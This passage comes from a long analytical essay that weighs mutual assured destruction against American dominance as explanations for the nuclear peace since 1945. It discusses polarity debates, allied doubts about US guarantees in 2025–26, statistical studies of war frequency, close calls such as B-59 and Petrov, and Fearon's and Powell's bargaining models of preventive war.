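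The Soviet Union also helped to prevent proliferation, which is a more awkward fact for the hegemonic explanation. The two superpowers worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, and Moscow was especially keen to keep West Germany from getting a bomb. Leopoldo Nuti, another of the reviewers, thinks American policy shifted towards non-proliferation as the Soviet Union gradually reached nuclear parity, which forced both governments to accept the status quo in Europe. If he is right, mutual vulnerability was one cause of the non-proliferation policy that admirers of American dominance cite in support of their view. This is compatible with Gavin's account, since he also stresses that Washington often cooperated with Moscow at the expense of America's allies.

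Keeping allies non-nuclear also carried a risk. The United States had to convince the Soviet Union that it would start a nuclear war over places such as West Berlin, which lay a hundred miles inside communist territory and could not be defended with conventional forces. In 1961, President de Gaulle of France doubted that the Americans would risk New York for Paris. To make its promise to defend allies more believable, the United States built forces that could strike Soviet weapons first. The analysts Glenn Kent and David Thaler described the aim as "optimum instability", meaning enough danger of an American first strike to deter the Soviets from starting a crisis, but not so much that a crisis would get out of control. So the policy may have reduced the number of nuclear states while making a superpower crisis more dangerous.

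Waltz would have called that a bad trade. He expected new nuclear states to behave cautiously, and he thought American opposition could not stop countries that felt insecure from getting the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan are evidence that it could. Whether new nuclear states would be cautious is harder to judge, because the policy he opposed kept their number small.

### A stake in the order

A dominant state can also give others less reason to want a new order. This idea began with the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. He thought some country had to keep a market open for other countries' goods, continue lending when money was scarce, and rescue banks in a panic. Other scholars extended the idea from finance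 to trade and security, and it became known as hegemonic stability theory.

According to the theory, a state will pay for something that everyone enjoys if its own share of the benefits exceeds the whole cost. Suppose an open trading system costs 10 a year to maintain and brings the world 50 in benefits, shared according to the size of each economy. A country with 30 per cent of the world economy receives 15, so it would gain even if it paid the whole bill. A country with 10 per cent receives only 5, so it would rather somebody else paid. Once the leading country's share falls below 20 per cent, paying the whole bill is no longer worthwhile, even if it is still the richest country in the world. Anderson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to non-proliferation, which benefits many states that do little to bring it about.

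A leader strong enough to provide all this is also strong enough to bully. G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that the United States made its power less frightening after 1945 by tying itself to alliances and institutions that gave weaker states a voice, and that those states accepted American leadership in return. Germany and Japan had gone to war for territory and raw materials. After the war, West Germany and Japan could buy what they needed and sell what they made in an open market that the US Navy protected.

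This helps explain why Germany and Japan stopped threatening the peace. It explains little about Soviet restraint, because the Soviet Union stayed outside the order and wanted to replace it. During the Cold War, guarantees, pressure and open markets mainly influenced countries inside the Western camp. The order expanded after 1991, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, so the argument about having a stake in the order applies better to China today than it did to the Soviet Union. The order also may not need a dominant state to sustain it. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can outlast the power that set them up, because members find them useful and replacing them would be hard.

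### One great power, or two?

Kenneth Waltz argued in 1964 that a world with two great powers was more stable than the alternatives. Each superpower relied mainly on its own strength, so losing an ally mattered less than it had in 1914, and allies were less able to drag their protector into a war. Each also watched the other everywhere, so it was less likely to misjudge what the other would fight for. On this view, the long peace of the Cold War came from the balance between two rivals, reinforced by nuclear weapons, and American predominance after 1991 removed a useful restraint.

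One reply is that Waltz himself, as Monteiro notes, later said he had confused peacefulness with durability, and came to define a stable system as one that lasts. Another, from Wohlforth (2012), is that many scholars think superpower rivalry made regional wars far deadlier than they would otherwise have been. Neither reply shows that war is more likely between two great powers than between a single great power and its strongest rival, which is the comparison that matters for nuclear war.

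Monteiro's own criticism of American dominance concerns weaker states. During the Cold War, a government at odds with Washington could look to Moscow for protection. After 1991 it had nobody to turn to. Saddam Hussein's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained after the Gulf War that "We don't have a patron anymore." Such a state has to defend itself, and the surest way is to build a nuclear weapon. The United States has strong reasons to object, since it could hardly coerce or overthrow a regime that had one. The weaker state may think that it would probably lose a war, but that giving up its programme would leave it at American mercy for good. So it may keep the programme, which can lead to a preventive war.

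North Korea fits the argument well. It had worked on a bomb for years without openly becoming a nuclear power, and Monteiro thinks it moved quickly to become one after the United States began overthrowing hostile governments in the years after 2001. The American lead that reassured South Korea therefore probably also helped to push North Korea toward nuclear weapons.

He also compares how often great powers have been at war since 1816. A "great-power year" is one year for one great power, so two superpowers count as two great-power years every calendar year.

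| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–89 | One, 1990–2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Spent at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |

Wohlforth calls this a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". By broader measures, such as a person's chance of dying in organised violence, he thinks the period was the most peaceful since the modern system of states emerged in the seventeenth century. The comparison is lopsided because the Cold War column averages the United States with the Soviet Union, while the last column covers only the United States. But even if all 14 Cold War years at war had been American, the United States would have been at war for 14 of its 44 years, or 32 per cent, so its share of time at war at least nearly doubled after the Cold War.

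Monteiro and Wohlforth disagree less than this suggests. Monteiro accepts that wars between great powers are impossible when there is only one. This is partly a matter of definition, since a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would be just as terrible if Russia no longer counted as a great power. Wohlforth accepts that a lead in power does not by itself explain the calm among the major states, and that the United States must also choose to provide security in the regions that matter most, so he now relies on hegemony as well as unipolarity.

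American influence failed to prevent the Kargil war of 1999 between India and Pakistan, both nuclear states, but it helped to end it. Pakistani forces crossed into Indian-held Kashmir that spring, while the United States was bombing Yugoslavia. Monteiro suggests that a distracted great power may leave room for such wars, though he concedes that the Pakistani plans were years old. The fighting wound down after President Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw.

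Christopher Fettweis rejects the claim that American dominance caused the decline of war. In *Unipolarity, Hegemony, and the New Peace*, he finds little evidence for it and argues that the two probably just happened at the same time. Armed conflict also fell in places where the United States took little interest. If he is right, peace should survive the end of American dominance, whereas Wohlforth's argument implies that it will weaken if the United States withdraws.

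Layne argues in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* that states were resisting the United States after 1991, but in quieter ways than forming a coalition against it. Wohlforth's side took the absence of such a coalition as a good sign. One way was "leash-slipping", in which a country builds up its own forces so that it can act without American permission. A country that doesn't fear an American attack can still do this if it doubts that its interests will always coincide with America's.

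### The guarantees in 2025 and 2026

That doubt has grown quickly among the countries that American guarantees were meant to reassure. The 2026 US National Defense Strategy contains no clear commitment to extended deterrence, according to *ABD'nin nükleer şemsiyesi kapanırsa ne olacak* in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. Rasmus Jarlov, who chairs the Danish parliament's defence committee, has said he very much doubts that President Trump would risk American cities to protect European ones. *أوروبا وكندا واليابان وكوريا الجنوبية تبحث بديل «المظلة النووية الأميركية»* (2026), a survey of the debate in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, includes his remark and also reports that Canadians are openly discussing the merits of having nuclear weapons.

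France has offered Europeans a partial substitute. President Macron has announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992 and a policy of "forward deterrence", under which nuclear-armed French aircraft would deploy temporarily to other European countries. Nine governments have joined, including Germany's. But Macron has not promised to use French weapons to defend them. France would act to protect its own "vital interests", which it deliberately leaves vague. Sweden has talked to both Britain and France about hosting their nuclear forces in wartime, and Lithuania and Finland are considering looser limits on nuclear weapons on their soil.

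Public support in South Korea for building its own nuclear weapons is at a record high. The columnist Skand Tayal reports in *How Dependable Are US Security Guarantees For Japan, S. Korea* that Trump and President Lee Jae Myung agreed in August 2025 to discuss letting the country reprocess spent reactor fuel. Reprocessing yields plutonium, so allowing it would relax a restriction that the US has enforced since the 1970s. Japan already has the technology, and Tayal estimates that it would need three to five years to build a credible arsenal. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has not ruled out revising the country's three non-nuclear principles, which forbid it to possess, make or host nuclear weapons.

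None of these governments has decided to build a bomb. Allies have doubted the guarantee before, and in 2023 Washington calmed Seoul with a declaration promising closer consultation and more visible deployments. Anderson and colleagues read that episode as a sign that the United States now has to offer more for the same restraint. They blame a long decline in relative power, political division at home and a loss of legitimacy abroad. By one widely used index, the American share of world power fell from 15 per cent in 1989 to 13 per cent in 2016, while China's rose from 11 to 23 per cent. That index overstates China's power because it gives weight to things like population and steel output. The American decline is clearer in the nuclear industry. Of 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, Russia and China supplied 19 and the United States four, so Washington has less to offer in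 return for strict safeguards.

The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press think the American nuclear guarantee to South Korea is failing, and that no president could easily fix the cause. In a *Foreign Affairs* article, summarised in the Ukrainian site Glavcom's *Ядерна парасолька США дала тріщину*, they argue that threats to fight a nuclear war for allies were barely believable even with the high stakes of the Cold War. They expect Washington to hesitate more than it used to because North Korea will soon be able to hit American cities.

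Lind and Press think South Korea could either share American nuclear weapons, as some NATO members do, or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and build its own. South Korea has suitable submarines, aircraft and mobile missiles, and lacks only the warheads. If it chose to build them, Lind and Press would want the United States to protect it until they were ready. That would reverse the policy against South Korean nuclear weapons that Washington forced on Seoul in the 1970s. It would also require South Korea to trust the American guarantee during the years when North Korea had most reason to test it.

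## Does the record since 1945 show that either of them did?

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are compatible with many levels of risk besides a steady 1 per cent. Suppose the chance of nuclear war, *p*, is the same every year, and what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war is then (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war |
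| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 5% | 2% |

Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis if it gave the observed outcome less than a 5 per cent chance. By that standard we can rule out a constant yearly risk above about 3.6 per cent, but not a lower one. Someone who thought in 1945 that a yearly risk of 1 per cent and one of 0.1 per cent were equally likely should by now favour the lower figure by only about two to one.

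The assumptions behind this sum are unrealistic. The danger was surely greater in October 1962 than in an ordinary month of the 1990s. If the Cuban missile crisis carried a one in three chance of nuclear war and the rest of the period carried no risk, the world still had a 67 per cent chance of avoiding one. The years may not be independent either. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* finds that the gaps between conflicts between states from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. If nuclear war followed the same pattern, a long peace would be less surprising, and the longer it lasted, the less likely it would be to end in any given year.

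Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) points out that people can study the record only if enough of them survive. Taleb thinks this has mattered much more since about 1960 because of nuclear weapons. Correcting for this survivorship bias can only raise our estimate of the risk, though probably not by much, because most possible nuclear wars would have left enough people to study the record.

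### Do nuclear states fight each other less?

We can't tell what caused the absence of nuclear war from how long it has lasted. We can get more evidence by also studying conventional wars and checking whether two nuclear-armed states fight each other less than other pairs do. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, examined every pair of states in the world and found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both had nuclear weapons and rose when only one did. Nuclear pairs also took more risks in minor disputes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts.

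Bell and Miller (2013) reproduced Rauchhaus's results using his data and code, but found a computational error that had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, their 2015 article, notes that previous work implied that nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. Using methods they consider better, including accounting for each pair's earlier conflicts, Bell and Miller found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and others, either in wars or in lesser clashes. They point out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other, since most of them are far apart and a war between great powers would be ruinous even without nuclear weapons.

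A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that nuclear weapons have no effect. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counts 44 pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1954 and 2010, with 1,115 pair-years in total. Kargil is the only conflict between such states in that period that is usually counted as a war, which by convention requires 1,000 battle deaths. If nuclear weapons had halved the expected number of wars in this sample from two to one, no statistical test could have detected the effect.

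It is also hard to choose a fair comparison. On Bailo and Goldsmith's scale of conflict, which runs from 0 to 6, nuclear pairs averaged 0.25 and pairs without nuclear weapons averaged 0.01. But the non-nuclear pairs include countries like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about. And 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs, including Britain and France, had no conflict, so they are little help in judging whether the bomb restrains enemies.

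Bailo and Goldsmith therefore compared each of three rivalries with an artificial pair of countries. For India and Pakistan, they weighted a pool of other pairs with a similar history of conflict so that the mixture behaved much like India and Pakistan before 1990, the year they say Pakistan got the bomb. After 1990, India and Pakistan fought more than the artificial pair. China and India, a nuclear pair from 1988, did not fight more than theirs, and neither did North Korea and the United States after 2006, although the data there cover only a few years. So the stability-instability paradox appeared in one case out of three. Even that case is doubtful, because a revolt broke out in Indian-held Kashmir at about the time Pakistan got the bomb, and this method can't easily separate the effects of the two.

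Other studies have found some restraint. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that the opponents of nuclear states held back from violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed Bell and Miller's evidence, allowing for differences among pairs of states, and found that nuclear states were less likely to become targets in military disputes. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflicts to the data and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in them.

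The very large effect reported in 2009 has not held up, but the idea that nuclear weapons make opponents more careful about direct violence has moderate support. This only partly supports MAD, because most of these studies record which states have nuclear weapons, not whether those weapons would survive an attack. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) addresses that distinction with a model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, as the stability-instability paradox implies.

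### Has war declined at all?

Both explanations assume that something changed after 1945. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it did, and that the modern state, trade and the spread of reason have made people less violent. Much of his evidence is deaths in war as a share of population. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller objects that this share falls whenever population grows faster than deaths in war, and world population has grown enormously. Braumoeller also said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Pinker took one of his graphs from an unpublished conference paper, and that it was the only one of the paper's six graphs that showed a decline.

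Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used absolute numbers instead. His data cover 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, and he calls a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Large wars began once every 6.2 years on average up to 1939 and once every 12.8 years from 1940 onwards, but the difference could be due to chance. When he kept the dates of the wars and drew their sizes at random from the whole record, 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a calm at least as long and as quiet as the one since 1940. He calculates that the present pattern would have to last about another century to be convincing evidence of change.

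Clauset tested whether such a calm could turn up anywhere in the record, but someone who credits nuclear weapons or American power would test the years after 1940 in particular. If the 24 large wars in his data had arrived at a constant average rate, about 8.5 should have begun between 1940 and 2003. Only five did, and at that rate the chance of five or fewer is about 15 per cent. This suggests more strongly than Clauset's figure that the calm was not due to chance, but it is still well short of the usual standard of proof.

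Braumoeller gets a similar answer from a longer period. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he counts about two wars a century that engulfed the whole system of great powers, which is a risk of 2 per cent a year. At that risk, the world would have about a 24 per cent chance of going 70 years without such a war, and he thinks it would take 150 years without one to establish a trend. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, describes a Victorian writer who was impressed that his country had recently been at peace for nearly forty years, although that peace had already ended when he wrote.

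Other methods do find a change. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) looked for dates when the statistical pattern of deaths shifted, and found them in the 1830s and around 1910, 1950 and 1994. Pinker's defenders also think his critics attack a cruder theory than the one he holds. According to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), he claims an uneven and reversible decline, mostly since 1945.

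A war between two smaller states can be large by Clauset's definition, so none of this is quite the comparison we need. Great powers fought one another in wars that began in 1853, 1870, 1904, 1914 and 1939, among other years. Since 1945 the only clear case is Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought from 1950 to 1953, before China had nuclear weapons. This looks like a real change to most historians, but there are too few such wars on either side of 1945 to confirm it statistically.

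### What else could have kept the peace?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who gave the period its name in *The Long Peace* (1986), credited several causes. He thought nuclear deterrence mattered, but so did the simplicity of a world with two great powers and the fact that the American and Soviet economies hardly depended on each other. He also credited a cooling of ideological ambition, unwritten rules such as leaving the other side's sphere of influence alone, and spy satellites, which let each government count the other's missiles. If he is right, the peace might survive the loss of one cause. It would also be very hard to find out how much each contributed, because most were present at the same time.

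John Mueller went further in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). He argued that the superpowers were broadly satisfied with what they had, and that the memory of the Second World War would have deterred them from another one even without nuclear weapons. He compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional world war to jumping from the fifth floor. The first is more frightening, but people who enjoy life avoid both. Bell and Miller's results fit his view, but the history before 1945 fits it less well, since Germany started the Second World War only 21 years after the First ended. Leaders who start a conventional war can hope to win quickly and with few losses, as Hitler did against France, but that is much harder to hope for against a nuclear power.

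Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) starts from cases that MAD can't explain. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, both to opponents without nuclear weapons, yet neither used the bomb. Tannenwald argues that leaders had come to see its use as unacceptable for a civilised state, and that this feeling grew stronger over the decades. Leaders also had practical reasons for restraint, because guerrillas make poor nuclear targets, allies would have been appalled, and Moscow or Beijing might have responded to a nuclear attack on Vietnam. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a majority of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it would save 20,000 American soldiers. So if there is a taboo, it may be stronger among officials than among voters.

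The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks scholars have been too quick to explain why nuclear war has been avoided. If some crises ended safely because of things nobody controlled, such as a malfunction or a disobedient subordinate, luck is part of the explanation. He also warns that treating every crisis survived as a success for deterrence will make people overconfident about the next one.

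### Close calls

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the missile crisis, American destroyers hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been out of touch with Moscow, the air was hot and foul, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, may have believed that war had begun. According to one officer's later account, Savitsky ordered the torpedo made ready and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Other members of the crew remembered it less dramatically. Christian Ruhl said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Arkhipov "famously helped prevent a nuclear torpedo launch", but nobody knows how close Savitsky was to firing.

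On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) argues that without Arkhipov and Petrov, the world might already have had a nuclear war. That is possible, but if Petrov had passed on the warning as genuine, other people would still have had to believe it and decide to launch.

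The logic of MAD helped Petrov reach the right answer, but it seems to have done very little on B-59. Petrov later explained that a real American attack would not begin with just five missiles. He was reasoning as a strategist would, since a first strike that leaves the enemy able to retaliate is suicidal. But fear of a disarming strike was also the reason the Soviet Union had built the warning system. In the case of B-59, Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared a nuclear war and were trying to avoid one, but the weapon was in the hands of an exhausted captain who couldn't speak to either of them.

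To estimate the risk from close calls, we would need to know how many there were and how likely each was to cause a war. Ten incidents that each had a 5 per cent chance, for example, would together have had a 40 per cent chance. But nobody can measure the individual chances, and we don't know the number of incidents. Bennett, in a chapter on learning from nuclear close calls, points out that governments have strong incentives to hide both the incidents and how their warning and launch procedures work. The hidden cases might be worse than the famous ones, which might themselves have been exaggerated in retelling.

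Luck and deterrence also overlap more than the debate suggests. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of several books critical of the theory of the nuclear revolution, argues that these books strengthen one part of it, the claim that fear of accidental escalation restrains states. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles partly because he thought events were slipping out of control. That fear was justified only because something really could go wrong, and on some days avoiding war also took luck.

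### When nuclear states have fought

On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and killed about 30 of them. China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and could do little to the Soviet Union with the few weapons it had. MAD did not exist between the two countries, yet the weaker one attacked. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites but settled for limited fighting and then talks. American dominance explains little of this, because Washington was not protecting either country. Soviet restraint might be explained by Brodie's looser idea that even a fair chance of retaliation deters, or by the prospect of a conventional war against the world's most populous country.

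In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, Sino-Soviet conflict rose substantially after China got the bomb. It had been low in the preceding years, when only the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, but the two countries had also been allies for much of that time. Over the longer run, conflict between them was not markedly different from its level before 1949.

The Kargil war of 1999 comes closer to a test. India had the stronger army, but it fought uphill against entrenched Pakistani troops on its own side of the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, rather than cross the line to cut them off. V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, said political leaders wanted to win international support. If so, India held back partly because American opinion counted for a great deal in the international order. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly disagrees, arguing that a government that had defied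 the world with nuclear tests a year earlier, and faced an angry public and an election, would not have held back because of foreign opinion. He attributes India's restraint to Pakistan's nuclear weapons, as does Gerchicoff (2013) in *Restraining Kargil*. Bailo and Goldsmith compare these accounts and conclude that the available evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

Pakistan's decision to cross the line is easier to interpret. It crossed within a year of both countries' nuclear tests, so those tests didn't deter it, and it may have counted on its own weapons to limit India's reply. American power ended up helping India when Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw. His demand gave Pakistan's prime minister a way out of a war that his country was losing.

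In May 2025 India was much less restrained. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir in April, India fired missiles at targets well inside Pakistan, and over four days the exchange spread to air bases on both sides. Pakistan had more warheads in 2025 than in 1999, so nuclear weapons alone don't easily explain India's caution in 1999. Perhaps Indian leaders had learned from smaller strikes in 2016 and 2019 that they could go further without starting a nuclear war. That would fit the stability-instability paradox, but it would also fit a government that was slowly becoming overconfident.

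The fighting stopped on 10 May. President Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it. Pakistan thanked him, but India insisted that the two armies had settled it directly. The longer record in South Asia supports the case for deterrence. Rakesh Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, counts three full wars between India and Pakistan before their 1998 tests, one of which split Pakistan in two. Since the tests, he counts the Kargil conflict and five militarised crises. He thinks nuclear deterrence has "undoubtedly" helped to prevent a full-scale war. That seems right, though it has not prevented a good deal of more limited fighting.

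### What each explanation predicts

The MAD and American dominance explanations differ on which years should have been dangerous, and that is easier to check than the motives of governments.

| Period | If MAD kept the peace | If American dominance did | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945–49, American monopoly | Nothing restrains the United States | Fairly safe | Berlin blockade, no nuclear use |
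| 1949 to mid-1960s, American superiority | Dangerous until Soviet forces are secure | Safest while the American lead is widest | Korea, Berlin, Cuba |
| Later 1960s to 1991, parity | No superpower war, fighting elsewhere | More dangerous as the gap closes | Fewer direct confrontations, wars in Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan |
| From 1991, unipolarity | Little change between nuclear powers | Calm, among smaller states too | Fewer new conflicts, but Kargil and a North Korean bomb |
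| From the 2010s, China's rise | No direct war between great powers | Growing danger | Ukraine, India and Pakistan in 2025, no direct great-power war |

MAD explains the Cold War better than American dominance does. The worst superpower crises came while the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, and nothing as dangerous as the Cuban crisis followed once both sides had secure forces, with the possible exception of 1983. A defender of American dominance could reply that the gap never closed on Organski and Kugler's measure, national output. They could also reply that the crises over Berlin were partly about Germany's future, and faded once Washington had made it clear that West Germany would not get a bomb. The second reply is better because it explains how American power helped end a specific danger. But it works only if Moscow also had reason to stop pressing over Berlin, and mutual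 vulnerability was one such reason.

American dominance explains the years after 1991 better than MAD does. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes Braumoeller's finding that the rate at which states start conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. MAD doesn't explain the fall, since the American and Russian arsenals still deterred each other as before. The timing fits American dominance, but it fits the end of a global rivalry equally well. Braumoeller prefers an explanation that lies between the two. He argues in the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) that international orders mostly keep the peace among their own members and make war with rival orders more likely. On that account, the American-led order pacified western Europe but also helped cause the Cold War.

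MAD can't explain the peace of 1945 to 1949. American dominance explains why the Soviet Union was careful in those years, but not why the United States was, unless one also appeals to American aims or an early form of Tannenwald's taboo.

The war in Ukraine since 2022 fits both explanations. Russia invaded a country that had neither nuclear weapons nor an American guarantee. It has not invaded Poland or the Baltic states, which have the guarantee, even though many of Ukraine's weapons arrive through Poland. The United States has sent Ukraine weapons but no troops to fight Russian ones, and President Biden said he wanted to avoid a third world war. Fear of nuclear war seems to have kept the two largest nuclear powers from fighting each other directly, while American guarantees seem to have determined which countries were safe from attack.

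## Why can a shift in power lead to a war that both sides would rather avoid?

MAD and American dominance are both accounts of how a settled balance of power keeps the peace. A changing balance is a separate problem, and the theory about it starts from the question of why governments ever go to war. The loser could have handed over whatever the winner gains without a fight, which would have saved both sides the expense of war, and governments can understand this and still fight.

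Fearon (1995) gives a simple example in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Political scientists call the set of such deals the bargaining range.

If one state had an 80 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth $60 to it and nothing to its opponent. Both would then prefer to war any deal that gave the stronger state between $60 and $100, a range as wide as before. So an unequal balance doesn't cause war by itself, because the weaker side can accept a smaller share. This is a problem for Gilpin's idea that a challenger attacks when its expected gains exceed its costs. If the challenger would gain by fighting, its opponent would do better to offer it a larger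 share.

One reason deals fail is that governments know things about their own forces that others don't, and have reason to bluff. If each state in Fearon's example were sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance. Japan couldn't easily correct the Russians, because they would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

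Hidden information doesn't explain every war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and went to war once it was more certain. Powell also doubts that states fight because some things, like a throne, can't be divided. Two states could toss a weighted coin that gave each the same chance of winning it as a war would, and avoid the destruction of fighting. But the loser might then fight anyway, so Powell concludes that the real obstacle is getting states to keep their agreements.

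### Why a promise is not enough

Fearon explained preventive war in the same way. A rising state would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, and the declining state would like to believe it. But no court or police force can hold the rising state to its word, and once it is stronger it will gain by asking for more. Both governments know this in advance. This commitment problem can lead the declining state to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

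In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. This can happen when neither government is aggressive or mistaken about the other, so more honest diplomacy wouldn't solve the problem.

In 1914, Russia's growing power alarmed German leaders. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary feared for its survival, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks Germany's fear of a stronger Russia made Berlin much more willing to risk war. He doesn't think it caused the war by itself, because Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

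A rising state can sometimes reduce the danger by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon suggests this was the point of "compensation" in older European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory might let its rivals gain some too.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that two states divide a pie worth 1 every year. Each values next year's pie at 0.9 of this year's, so owning every pie from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. War can happen only once, and the winner takes every pie from then on. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war fought this year and a 0.4 chance of winning one fought later. Fighting reduces its payoff by 1.

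If it fights now, it can expect

0.6/0.1 − 1 = 5.

If it waits, the rising state will offer it just enough next year to prevent a war, which is 0.4/0.1 − 1, or 3. The most the rising state can add is the whole of this year's pie. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (0.4/0.1 − 1) = 3.7.

So the declining state fights, because the rising state would have to give it 2.3 this year to prevent the war, and only 1 is available.

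Suppose war costs the rising state 1 as well, so fighting now is worth 3 to it. An agreement to give the declining state 60 per cent of every pie would be worth 6 to the declining state and 4 to the rising one, more than either can expect from war. But from next year the rising state could take 70 per cent, because the declining state would accept 30 per cent rather than fight. The declining state therefore can't believe the rising state's promise to keep taking only 40 per cent.

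If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.58, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (0.58/0.1 − 1), or 5.32, and it doesn't fight. It would have a reason to fight if its chance fell below about 0.54 in one year. If its chance fell from 0.6 to 0.4 in ten equal yearly steps, it would end up just as weak as if it had fallen all at once, but it would never have a reason to fight, because at each step the rising state could offer it enough to make waiting better than war.

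Powell turned this into a general condition. War follows if the shift adds more to what the rising state could get by fighting than the two states save by not fighting. In the example the states save 2, since the pies are worth 10 and war is worth only 5 and 3. The rising state could get 5 by fighting next year, which is worth 4.5 today, or 1.5 more than it could get by fighting now. Because 1.5 is less than 2, war isn't inevitable by Powell's test.

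The calculation above produced a war because it used Fearon's assumption that the rising state makes the demands and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. If the declining state kept those savings, waiting would be worth 5.5 to it and it wouldn't fight. But if its chance of winning fell to 0.3, the shift would add 2.4, and the declining state would fight however well it bargained.

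Powell found the same mechanism in pre-emptive war. If striking first brings a large advantage, a government that negotiates instead gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is also a shift of power, and a very fast one. Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

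The example assumes that war settles the matter for good, which is one of its weak points. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories of this kind don't adequately explain how fighting leads back to peace. A rising state that survives a war can start rising again, and it still can't promise restraint. So a preventive attack that only delays a rival by a few years is worth much less than the example suggests.

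### Adding nuclear retaliation

Now suppose that war is certain to bring nuclear retaliation, which raises the damage from 1 to 100. Fighting is then worth 6 − 100 = −94. Waiting can't be worth less than zero, so the declining state never fights, however fast it is falling behind.

If retaliation comes only with probability *q*, the expected cost is 100*q*. When *q* is 4 per cent or more, the declining state will have nothing to gain from fighting next year. The rising state could then take everything, which makes waiting worth at most this year's pie. War pays when

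6 − 100*q* > 1, which means *q* < 5%.

Below 4 per cent, war pays as well. With no shift in power it never pays, at any value of *q*, because the other state can always offer something better. Smaller shifts have lower limits:

| Chance of winning from next year (0.6 now) | War pays if the chance of retaliation is below |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6 (no shift) | never pays |
| 0.58 | never pays |
| 0.54 | 1.4% |
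| 0.52 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 or lower | 5% |

These limits treat retaliation as the only cost of war. Adding back the original cost of 1 lowers the 5 per cent limit to 4 per cent.

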